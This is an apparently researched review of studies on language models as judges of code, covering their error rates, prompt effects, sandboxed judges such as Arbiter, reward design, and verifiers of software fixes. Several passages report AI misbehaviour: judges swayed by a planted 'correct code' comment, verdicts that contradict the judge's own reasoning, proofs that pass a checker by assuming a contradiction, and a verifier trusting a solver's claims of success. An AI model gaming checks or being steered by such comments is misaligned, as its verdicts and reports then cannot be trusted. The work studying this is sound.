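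A judge that understands no code can still lower either error rate by accepting or rejecting more programs. If it accepts 70% of programs at random, it will accept 70% of the incorrect ones and reject 30% of the correct ones. The two rates add up to 100% for any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and to zero for a perfect judge. Their sum therefore measures how well a judge tells correct programs from incorrect ones, and the split between them shows how strict it is.

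### Eight judges of Java and Python functions

Crupi and colleagues tested eight language models as judges of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, most of them written by the same models and the rest by people. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python it accepted 35% of the incorrect functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. These two error rates add up to 78% in Java and 89% in Python, and random guessing would give 100%, so its verdicts were only somewhat better than chance. It also leaned towards accepting functions in Java and rejecting them in Python, which neither explanation predicts.

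The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 79% of the incorrect Java functions and 82% of the correct ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

The human-written functions had all passed their tests, so any rejection of one counts as false. For model-written functions, the table shows the share each judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests, averaged over the eight models that wrote them.

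| Judge | Correct human-written Java functions rejected | Model-written Java functions: share accepted minus share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 25% | +49.8 points |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 24% | +53.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 36% | +30.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 22% | +50.5 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 42% | +32.9 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 27% | +44.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72% | +8.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 47% | +28.0 |

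All eight judges accepted too many of the models' functions and too few of the human ones. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. But part of this contrast is inevitable, because all the human functions were correct and a judge could not accept too many of them. For correct functions alone, the published averages imply that GPT-4-turbo rejected about a fifth of those that models wrote and 47% of those that people wrote. This difference is still large, but the human functions may have been harder to judge, because they cover every problem in the set, while the models' correct functions cover only the problems that the models could solve.

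To find out why the judges made mistakes, Crupi and colleagues read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections by each judge. Most of the false acceptances came from missed faults or missing context. In 33% of the false rejections, the judge made something up, either criticising a statement that wasn't in the function or complaining that the function ignored a requirement it actually met. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood a statement in the code. Less often, it objected to a call whose definition it could not see, or rejected a function for being inefficient. In a few cases the judge was right and the tests had missed a bug.

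Judges sometimes reject a correct program by criticising code it doesn't contain. These false rejections fit the view that judges often fail to follow what a program does, and hidden bugs cannot explain them.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five judges on over 700 tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. The tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, and from QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms with a known bug in each. With the simplest of three prompts, the judge only had to say whether the code met the requirement. The second also required a short explanation, and the fullest required the judge to explain any "no" and to fix the code.

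The table compares the shortest prompt with the fullest. Each cell gives the share of faulty programs accepted, then the share of correct programs rejected.

| Judge | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 3.7% / 35.9% | near 0% / 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 5.5% / 34.1% | 10.3% / 34.7% | 7.7% / 39.6% |
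| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0.6% / 36.0% | 6.6% / 58.5% | 5.4% / 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.1% / 84.1% | 3.6% / 74.7% | 1.9% / 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% / 35.9% | 4.9% / 48.8% | 5.3% / 60.9% | 4.3% / 74.3% |

False rejection was far more common than false acceptance, even with the shortest prompt. Jin and Chen call this over-correction. The fullest prompt made all five judges stricter, and with it GPT-4o rejected nearly nine in ten correct MBPP programs. It also made the judges worse overall, raising the sum of the two error rates for every judge on both collections, from 29% to 73% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

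This result may still be consistent with the finding that reasoning helps judges of code, because the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes in order, so a later explanation can't inform the verdict. The request for a fix may instead suggest to the judge that something needs fixing.

Some results show the opposite. When Mistral had to add only an explanation, its false rejections on HumanEval fell from 35.9% to 31.1%, but its false acceptances rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. The same request hardly changed Gemini's error rates.

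On QuixBugs, false acceptance was much more common for several judges. With the shortest prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones, while Gemini accepted 22.5% and rejected 25%. Llama accepted 27.5% of the faulty programs with the shortest prompt, 5% when it had to explain, and 30% when it also had to write a fix. With that last prompt it also rejected 77.5% of the correct programs, so it misjudged more than half of all the programs. With only 40 pairs, one program changes a rate by 2.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

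Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rejections of correct programs by the main reason in the judge's explanation.

| Reason given for rejecting a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| The program mishandles a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most" | 13.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the judge had misread | 11.7% |
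| All other reasons, including speed and style | 12.8% |

The most common reason judges gave for rejecting a program was a boundary error, but they often didn't name an input on which the program would fail. This suggests that judges know where bugs tend to occur and report one there without checking. Some rejections may have been reasonable, though. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a task description can allow more than one reading, and the reference program follows only one of them.

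The judges sometimes gave verdicts that contradicted their own explanations. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for such cases, and it found 61 among its own judgements. In 93% of these, it had rejected a program while describing it as correct. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it had accepted a program after pointing out a fault.

Even a correct rejection does not prove that the judge understood the bug. GPT-4o named the right type of bug in 59% of its correct rejections on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP. But the categories are strict. In one example, a program that counts digits should stop when the number reaches 0 but stops at 12. The judge pointed to this condition, but Jin and Chen counted its explanation as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

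### Planted bugs and real mistakes

The low rates of false acceptance on HumanEval and MBPP may not be strong evidence against the hidden-bug explanation, because the faults in those programs were planted, and a planted fault often breaks a program on ordinary inputs. The judges in Crupi and colleagues' study also rejected most mutated programs.

Moon et al. used mistakes that people had made in AtCoder's beginner contests. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, with one correct and one incorrect submission per problem. All the incorrect programs had received the verdict "wrong answer", so none failed just because it was slow or did not compile. They prompted the judge to reason before giving its verdict. These are the results for Python.

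| Judge | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.6% | 5.4% | 94.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 79.0% | 12.1% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 15.3% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 20.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 35.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 51.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.3% | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 88.0% | 93.3% |

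GPT-4o accepted 37% of these incorrect programs, compared with 2% to 4% of the faulty programs in HumanEval and MBPP. The most likely reason is that contestants usually try the examples in the problem statement before they submit, so the remaining bugs are ones the examples don't reveal. This fits the hidden-bug explanation, but the two studies also used different problems and prompts, which may account for part of the gap. To find out, researchers would have to test one judge on both planted bugs and real mistakes, using the same problems and the same prompt.

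The direction of the errors also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly the same sum, so they are about equally good at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but GPT-4o mostly accepted incorrect programs and Claude mostly rejected correct ones. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company, rejected more than half of the correct programs. A study with a single judge could therefore support either explanation, depending on the judge.

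### Comments, names and unused code

Moon et al. then changed the programs in six ways without changing their behaviour. They added a comment saying "correct code", a comment crediting an expert, a comment crediting a beginner, or two to three comments that misdescribe the program. They also replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters, or inserted an unused function.

The table shows how each change affected the share of Python programs that a judge accepted, in percentage points. The first figure is for correct programs and the second for incorrect ones.

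| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment "correct code" | +7.5 / +12.1 | +18.6 / +15.4 | +34.3 / +25.4 |
| Comment crediting an expert | −0.1 / +2.3 | −1.0 / −0.6 | −2.8 / 0.0 |
| Comment crediting a beginner | −5.1 / −7.9 | −11.0 / −6.1 | +0.5 / −1.4 |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | −24.2 / −19.4 | −15.5 / −4.8 | −24.5 / −9.5 |
| Random variable names | +2.6 / +7.7 | +8.8 / +11.7 | +1.0 / +1.6 |
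| One unused function | −7.0 / −4.1 | −3.5 / +0.5 | −4.6 / +0.7 |

When a two-word comment was added to the programs, the share of correct programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted rose from about half to 83%, but the share of incorrect programs it accepted also rose, from 17% to 42%. CodeLlama 34B accepted 98% of the incorrect programs with this comment. In some of the examples that Moon et al. describe, the judge's reasoning was sound but its verdict contradicted that reasoning.

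Misleading comments had the opposite effect, raising GPT-4o's false rejections from 15% to 40%. In one case, the judge repeated a false comment as its reason for rejecting a correct program. Comments don't change what a program prints, though one that describes the wrong task might reasonably make a reviewer suspicious.

Random variable names made most judges more likely to accept a program, although they make code harder for people to read. When Moon et al. varied the length of the names, one-letter names made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly less likely to accept a program, but names of two or more letters made it more likely to, and the effect grew with length. Adding more unused functions also had a clearer effect. With eight, Gemini accepted 53% of the incorrect programs instead of 37%. The judge may mistake long, complicated code for careful work.

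Asking Gemini to write test cases and work through them made it stricter without making it more accurate. It accepted 30% of the incorrect programs instead of 37%, but rejected 36% of the correct ones instead of 20%. The effect of misleading comments on correct programs shrank from 11 points to 3, but the comment "correct code" still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points.

Wrong expected outputs may explain some of the additional rejections. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined test suites that models wrote and a computer ran. The suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. In one experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote 164 suites. Of these, 115 ran properly but failed a correct program because the model got an expected output wrong, and only 15 crashed. The suites also caught 94% to 98% of incorrect programs, so they would look impressive if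 tested only on incorrect programs. When the researchers kept only suites that accepted known correct programs, false rejection fell to 5% or less, but fewer suites remained.

### The same two rates in maths

To say that judges miss more errors in code than in maths, we would need to know how often the same judges accept wrong answers and reject correct ones in both subjects. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for maths on 2,347 final-answer problems, using 15 models as both solvers and judges. None of its other tasks, which were knowledge questions and natural-language reasoning, involved code.

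Judges rejected more correct maths answers as the problems got harder, while their rate of false acceptance showed no clear trend. We would expect this from a judge that solves the problem again, because on a hard problem its own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct answer that differs from its own. False acceptance depended more on the strength of the solver. Judges accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers from strong solvers than from weak ones, which is consistent with code judges' lower scores on programs by stronger models.

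Judges can also accept flawed solutions very often in maths. In Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 accepted about four in five of the flawed olympiad solutions, a higher rate of false acceptance than GPT-4o's on contest programs. The olympiad problems were much harder, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the result rules out a general claim that judges notice errors in maths and overlook them in code. The claim is only partly tested for final-answer maths and short programs, the kinds of problem in JudgeBench.

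### Which mistake costs more

When a judge selects among many programs, how much each mistake matters depends on how many of the programs are correct. Suppose a solver writes ten programs and two are correct. If a judge's mistakes on different programs are unrelated, the error rates that Moon et al. measured for Python imply the following results for three of the judges.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted, of 2 | Incorrect programs accepted, of 8 | Chance of rejecting both correct programs |
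|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 | 1.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 0.6 | 33% |

A program that GPT-4o mini accepts is more likely to be correct than one that GPT-4o accepts, although GPT-4o is the better judge overall. A strict judge is useful if the solver can easily write another ten programs, because rejecting a correct program then wastes only a little computing time. But if there are only the original ten, a one-in-three chance of rejecting both correct ones is a serious drawback. In practice, programs for the same problem often resemble each other, so a judge that wrongly rejects one correct program is more likely to reject the other too.

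In training, false acceptance does the most damage when the solver is weak. If 10% of its programs are correct, a judge with GPT-4o's error rates would accept about 8 correct programs and 33 incorrect ones in every 100. Four out of five rewards would then go to incorrect programs, and the solver could learn to write more of them. Once 70% of the programs are correct, only about one reward in six would go to an incorrect program. False rejections waste good examples and may teach the solver to avoid unusual but correct methods. Penalizing the judge more heavily for false acceptance can help, but it risks making the judge too strict.

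When a judge reviews code for a programmer, a missed bug may reach users, while a false alarm takes time to investigate. On MBPP, Jin and Chen found that asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut its false acceptances from 19 to 0 but raised its false rejections from 184 to about 380, or roughly ten more false alarms for each extra bug caught. That might be acceptable for software that controls a medical device. But half of MBPP's programs are faulty, and when bugs are rarer, a larger share of rejections are false alarms. If one program in ten had a bug, more than three-quarters of GPT-4o's rejections would be false alarms even with the shortest prompt, and programmers might stop reading them.

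## What changes when the judge can run the program

A judge that can only read a program has to trace it on each input by reasoning, while a judge with a sandbox can run it. Running the program should remove most of the judge's mistakes if they come mainly from tracing code badly, but it should help much less if they come from failing to think of inputs that expose the bugs.

A judge with a sandbox still needs the correct output to compare against the program's. For small inputs, it can often get this by writing a slow, simple program that tries every possibility.

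### The same judge with and without a sandbox

Deng and colleagues tested this on USACO-Judge, their set of 900 C++ programs for problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs. The easy part has 270 programs for problems from the two lower divisions, and the hard part has 630 programs for harder problems, mostly from the two upper divisions. A judge that rejected every program would score about 67% on either part.

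The judge receives the problem statement and the program, but not the official tests or a reference solution. If it has a sandbox, it can also compile the program and run its own tests. With or without one, it returns a verdict and, if it rejects the program, a short script that prints a counterexample. Deng and colleagues then check whether that input is legal and whether the program fails on it.

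They ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B without a sandbox, with one, and after training it to use one. They call the trained version Arbiter. In this table, the share of faulty programs rejected is calculated from the published accuracy and the share of correct programs accepted.

| Problems and judge | Verdicts right | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected | Faulty programs broken by a counterexample |
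|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no sandbox | 66.4% | 51.1% | 74% | 32.0% |
| Easy, sandbox | 85.6% | 81.7% | 88% | 79.4% |
| Easy, sandbox and training | 94.2% | 85.0% | 99% | 96.6% |
| Hard, no sandbox | 64.6% | 24.6% | 85% | 21.7% |
| Hard, sandbox | 65.3% | 61.4% | 67% | 45.9% |
| Hard, sandbox and training | 84.5% | 67.3% | 93% | 79.4% |

The sandbox alone raised accuracy by 19 points on the easy problems but by less than a point on the hard ones, where the model still scored slightly below a judge that rejects everything. This suggests that the bottleneck on hard problems is thinking of the right test input.

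But the sandbox changed the model's judgments more than the accuracy figure suggests. Without it, the model rejected most of the hard programs, including three-quarters of the correct ones. Its two error rates added up to 91%, where guessing would give 100%. With the sandbox, they added up to 71%, and the model broke twice as many faulty programs. So the sandbox made the model a better judge of hard programs. Accuracy barely moved because the model also rejected fewer programs, in a set where two-thirds are faulty.

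The published figures imply that the model accepted about 21% of the faulty hard programs with the sandbox, up from about 13% without it. Some of this increase probably comes from testing itself, since a model may accept a faulty program because it passed a dozen tests. The model seems to have returned no usable verdict on roughly another tenth, perhaps because it ran out of time.

The sandbox helped the model a lot in confirming suspected bugs. When the model submitted a legal input against a faulty hard program, the program failed on it 28% of the time without the sandbox and 73% with it. A judge that can run the program can discard a counterexample that doesn't work and try another. Even with the sandbox, the model broke only 46% of the faulty hard programs. Training with the same tools raised that share to 79%, so much of the remaining difficulty was in knowing which inputs to try.

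On hard problems the model wrote about 11,000 tokens per program without the sandbox and 70,000 with it, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning rather than from running code. The benefit depends on the model. A larger open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 68.7% to 77.6% on the hard problems when given a sandbox, without special training.

### Strong judges that only read

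The strongest models in the study had no sandbox. The costs below include only the text each model writes, at the prices Deng and colleagues list.

| Judge | Sandbox | Easy: verdicts right | Hard: verdicts right | Hard: faulty programs broken | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no | 94.4% | 90.8% | 92.0% | $0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 94.8% | 82.4% | 87.6% | $1.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | no | 90.7% | 82.9% | 71.0% | $0.07 |
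| GLM-5.2 | no | 94.1% | 80.6% | 79.0% | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | yes | 96.3% | 77.6% | 65.3% | $0.03 |
| Arbiter | yes | 94.2% | 84.5% | 79.4% | $0.0045 |

GPT-5.5 found a working counterexample for 92% of the faulty hard programs without running any of them. It had to construct a suitable input and correctly predict that the program would fail on it. A model can therefore judge contest programs well without a sandbox, although having one let a much smaller model come close to the leading ones at a tiny fraction of the cost.

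These strong judges still make more mistakes on hard programs than on easy ones, but they err mostly by refusing correct code, which the hidden-bug explanation doesn't predict. On hard problems, GPT-5.5 failed to accept about 20% of the correct programs and failed to reject about 4% of the faulty ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were about 32% and 10%.

The ranking is less certain than it looks. The hard part covers only 21 problems, so the two-point gap between Arbiter and Claude means little. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote some of the programs, and Deng and colleagues tested neither model with a sandbox. The study has no maths problems, so it is no evidence of whether these models now judge code as well as they judge maths.

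### One counterexample proves a fault, but a failed search proves nothing

A counterexample settles the matter however unreliable the judge that found it. A failed search doesn't, but it is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the judge is at searching. Suppose a share c of the programs is correct and the judge breaks a share h of the faulty ones. The chance that a program it could not break is correct is

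c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − h)).

With one program in three correct, the hard part of USACO-Judge gives these results.

| Judge | Faulty programs broken | Chance that an unbroken program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no sandbox | 22% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, sandbox | 46% | 48% |
| Arbiter | 79% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, no sandbox | 92% | 86% |

When the untrained model searches for a failing test in its sandbox and finds none, the program is about as likely to be wrong as right. A judge that accepts every program that passes its own tests will accept many faulty ones unless it is very good at finding tests that expose bugs.

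The judge can do better by combining tests with an argument about the code. One program that Arbiter correctly accepted keeps a grid of numbers that only increase, and reports the largest sum in any square of a fixed size after each change. Arbiter compared the program with a brute-force solution on 100,000 random cases and found no difference. Those cases alone could not show whether the program was fast enough. Arbiter then worked out that one change can affect at most 625 squares, which limits the total work, and timed the program on a very large input.

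Only a proof can show that a program is correct. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 77 textbook algorithms together with proofs that a computer could check. With repeated attempts at repair, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40% of them in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic checker, but on only 8% in Lean, where the model has to construct the proof itself. Some answers passed the checker by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in the SWE-PROOF experiment, but it was given formal specifications, which a judge of an ordinary contest program doesn't have.

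### Rewarding counterexamples

Deng and colleagues first rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts, even though rejecting every program would have been right 85% of the time. The model's reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Its average number of sandbox uses per program also fell from 4.9 to less than one, because testing took effort and added little reward.

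The final version pays for evidence instead.

| What the judge does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts a correct program | 1.00 |
| Rejects a faulty program | 0.05 |
| ...and its script for the counterexample runs | +0.05 |
| ...and the input is legal | +0.10 |
| ...and the program fails on it | +0.75 |
| ...and the judge named the right type of failure | +0.05 |

A judge would now score about 0.04 on average if it rejected every program without giving a counterexample, and 0.15 if it accepted every program. It can score much higher only by finding bugs. If it finds a counterexample to a program that the official tests had accepted, it receives an extra 0.10, so it has no reason to defer to a wrong label.

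The reward for accepting can't require similar evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct. This can give the judge an incentive to accept a program that is probably faulty. Suppose the judge has a legal input that doesn't break the program. Rejecting earns 0.20 if the program is faulty, while accepting earns 1.00 if it is correct. If the other outcomes earn nothing, accepting earns more on average whenever the program has more than a one-in-six chance of being correct.

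Deng and colleagues tried to counter this by subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance. On USACO-Judge, they compared early versions of the judge with and without the penalty. The published rates for the 630 hard programs work out as follows.

| Penalty for false acceptance | Correct programs accepted, of 210 | Faulty programs accepted, of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 161 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 132 | 31 |

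The penalty prevented 15 false acceptances but caused 29 false rejections. The final version omits it. A developer who uses the judge to decide when to stop revising a program might prefer the stricter version with the penalty.

Verdicts alone are also a poor measure on UOJ-Bench, because every program is faulty and a judge that always rejects gets a perfect score. Only counterexamples show which judge found the bugs. On the harder part, the untrained Qwen model without a sandbox gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time and Arbiter 83.4%. But Qwen found counterexamples for only 10.9% of the programs, while Arbiter found them for 50.7%. GPT-5.5 found the most, at 77.0%.

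Arbiter also broke two USACO-Judge programs that the official tests had accepted. It compared the first, about groups of cows, with a brute-force solution on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer. It then noticed a loop whose number of steps is the square of the largest group's size, so it put all 200,000 cows in one group, for which the loop would have taken 40 billion steps. The other program used 0 to mean "no lower limit given", although 0 was also a legal limit. Given a single number whose minimum had to be 0, it reported that no solution existed. This bug closely resembles the one in the largest-sum function. For both programs, Arbiter got the idea for the test from reading the code and confirmed it in the sandbox.

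### Random inputs and chosen inputs

A sandbox can also be used to run many candidate programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, without knowing the right output. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of voting. On each input, the programs with the most common output get a point, and the program with the most points is selected.

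The vote fails when most programs share a bug. If 40 of 64 largest-sum programs start `best` at 0, they will outvote the 24 correct ones on every list of negative numbers. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and the problem has a single right output, then at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

The vote also needs inputs on which the programs produce different outputs. Ma and colleagues compared random inputs with official test inputs, without using the tests' expected outputs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, voting on 16 official inputs, which were designed to catch mistakes, selected a correct program clearly more often than voting on 64 random ones.

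They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to find such inputs. The model received two programs, experimented in a sandbox, and wrote a script that printed one input. During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if the two programs gave different outputs, 0 if they agreed, and −1 if the input was invalid. To separate the effect of training from that of the tools, Ma and colleagues also gave the sandbox to two models without this training. They used 64 inputs per problem from each method to choose among programs written by a 235-billion-parameter solver.

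| Source of the inputs | LiveCodeBench: correct program chosen | OJBench: correct program chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice of program) | 74.7% | 37.1% |
| Untrained 30B model with sandbox | 78.8% | 43.3% |
| Untrained 235B model with sandbox | 79.5% | 43.2% |
| Trained 30B model with sandbox | 82.4% | 47.3% |

The untrained 235-billion-parameter model did practically no better than the 30-billion-parameter model, while training improved the smaller model by about 4 points. Like the results for Arbiter, this suggests that a sandbox and a larger size do not automatically make a model good at finding revealing inputs.

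Random inputs still helped. When up to 512 of them per problem were used to choose among 64 programs written by the smaller of two solvers, the success rate on the Olympiad problems rose from 62.8% to 70.2%. With the trained model's inputs, it rose to 74.5%. On OJBench the results were almost the same, at 34.1% with random inputs and 34.9% with the trained model's.

Chosen inputs also revealed errors in the labels. One problem asks for the highest total from repeatedly removing two neighbouring numbers and scoring their difference. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed every test returned 159 and 167. The highest possible total is 159, so the program that returned 167 is wrong and the tests had missed it.

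### Choosing among many programs

Arbiter judges each program separately, so it can pick a correct program that differs from the majority. Deng and colleagues compared it with the methods in Ma and colleagues' study by measuring the share of problems for which each method chose a correct program from 64 candidates.

| Method | 30B solver: LiveCodeBench / OJBench | 235B solver: LiveCodeBench / OJBench |
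|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% / 28.9% | 74.7% / 37.1% |
| Reward model that only reads | 68.0% / 29.3% | 74.9% / 34.9% |
| Tests with expected outputs, written by a model | 71.4% / 31.3% | 80.3% / 39.5% |
| Vote on random inputs | 70.4% / 34.1% | 78.9% / 44.2% |
| Vote on chosen inputs | 73.7% / 34.9% | 82.9% / 48.6% |
| Arbiter, one review per program | 82.6% / 43.6% | 87.7% / 53.3% |
| Arbiter, eight reviews per program | 84.6% / 46.3% | 89.3% / 56.1% |
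| Perfect choice | 86.3% / 50.0% | 92.6% / 62.1% |

The general 8-billion-parameter reward model was hardly better than choosing at random, and worse on one of the four sets. With one review per program, Arbiter achieved between 65% and 82% of the possible gain. Toshniwal and colleagues' larger selector, which only read the programs, achieved between 22% and 64% on code by other solvers.

The rows are not entirely comparable because Deng and colleagues had to generate new sets of 64 programs, and Arbiter is built on a newer model than the one that chose inputs for the vote. The methods also used different amounts of computing. The vote on chosen inputs needed 512 searches per problem. Arbiter needed 64 for one review of each program, which would cost about $0.29 at its USACO-Judge price, and 512 for eight reviews, which would cost about $2.30.

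Arbiter's reports can also guide repairs. In an experiment on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B revised its programs after reading Arbiter's reports. Its expected score was 385 out of 600, above the 361 needed for a gold medal. When it relied on the contest system's verdicts and scores instead, with the same limit on submissions, it reached 335. In a separate test on 30 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a written explanation of the bug usually helped the solver more than the script that produced a counterexample, which proves that the program is wrong but doesn't explain why.

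### Software projects

Contest programs have a fixed format for input and output, but a verifier of fixes to real software often has to write tests for a vaguely described bug. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that execution-based verifiers, which usually run tests on a proposed fix, need more setup and can give brittle results, while execution-free verifiers can be less reliable and may respond to style.

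In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, to compare verifiers that run the code with verifiers that only read it. Their solver fixed 34.4% of the bugs in a single attempt. Given 26 attempts per bug, it produced at least one correct fix for 64.4%, which is the highest score a verifier could reach by choosing among those attempts.

| Verifier | Bugs fixed | Share of the possible gain |
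|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 0% |
| Execution-free | 42.8% | 28% |
| Execution-based | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both combined | 51.0% | 55% |

The two verifiers did about equally well but had different weaknesses. The execution-based one ran tests written by another model. For most bugs, fewer than 20% of these tests distinguished the best-ranked correct fixes from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug or failed even on the correct fix. For a few bugs, up to 10% of the tests passed an incorrect fix and failed a correct one.

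The execution-free verifier relied heavily on the solver's account of its work. It read the full record of each attempt, including the solver's thoughts and the output of the commands it ran. Jain and colleagues also trained a version that saw only the final fix, and its result was 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the version that saw the full record. In one failed attempt, the verifier gave most attention to passages where the solver said it had solved the problem, and it accepted the fix.

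To combine the two, Jain and colleagues keep only the fixes that the execution-free verifier scores highest, so that a bad test can't lead them to choose a fix with a low score. They then choose the fix that passes the most tests, and use the execution-free score to break ties.

A better-trained verifier that doesn't run code can beat verifiers that run tests. Shum and colleagues had SWE-RM, one such verifier, choose among 32 attempts by two versions of Qwen3-Coder at each of the same 500 tasks.

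| Verifier | Runs tests | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: bugs fixed | Qwen3-Coder-Max: bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | yes | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, test-based | yes | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, execution-free | no | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | no | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM still relies partly on execution. Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples by running tests, and the records it reads contain the results of the solver's own tests. It also needs to see the whole record. When they limited it to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts and fixed 67.4% of the bugs with Qwen3-Coder-Max. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them and fixed 74.4%. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can judge a fix from the code alone.

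A verifier that is good at selecting correct fixes can still be a bad source of rewards for training. Shum and colleagues found two execution-free verifiers that improved selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training a solver with the first went smoothly, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The second verifier separated good attempts from bad ones less clearly, and its scores did not match their chance of success. Selection only requires that a correct attempt score highest, but in training the solver learns from the score of every attempt, so badly scaled scores harm training even when the top choice is right.

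Training worked best when the reward combined SWE-RM's score with the test result. An attempt that passed received 1 plus the score, and a completed attempt that failed received the score alone, so the solver could learn which of two failed attempts was closer to success. After this training, the solver fixed 54.8% of the bugs, compared with 51.8% after training on test results alone. The difference is 15 bugs out of 500, which could partly be chance, but the combined reward also did better on four other sets of tasks. With SWE-RM's score alone, the solver improved faster at first but ended up doing worse than with the combined reward, probably because some of the scores were wrong and there were no test results to correct them.
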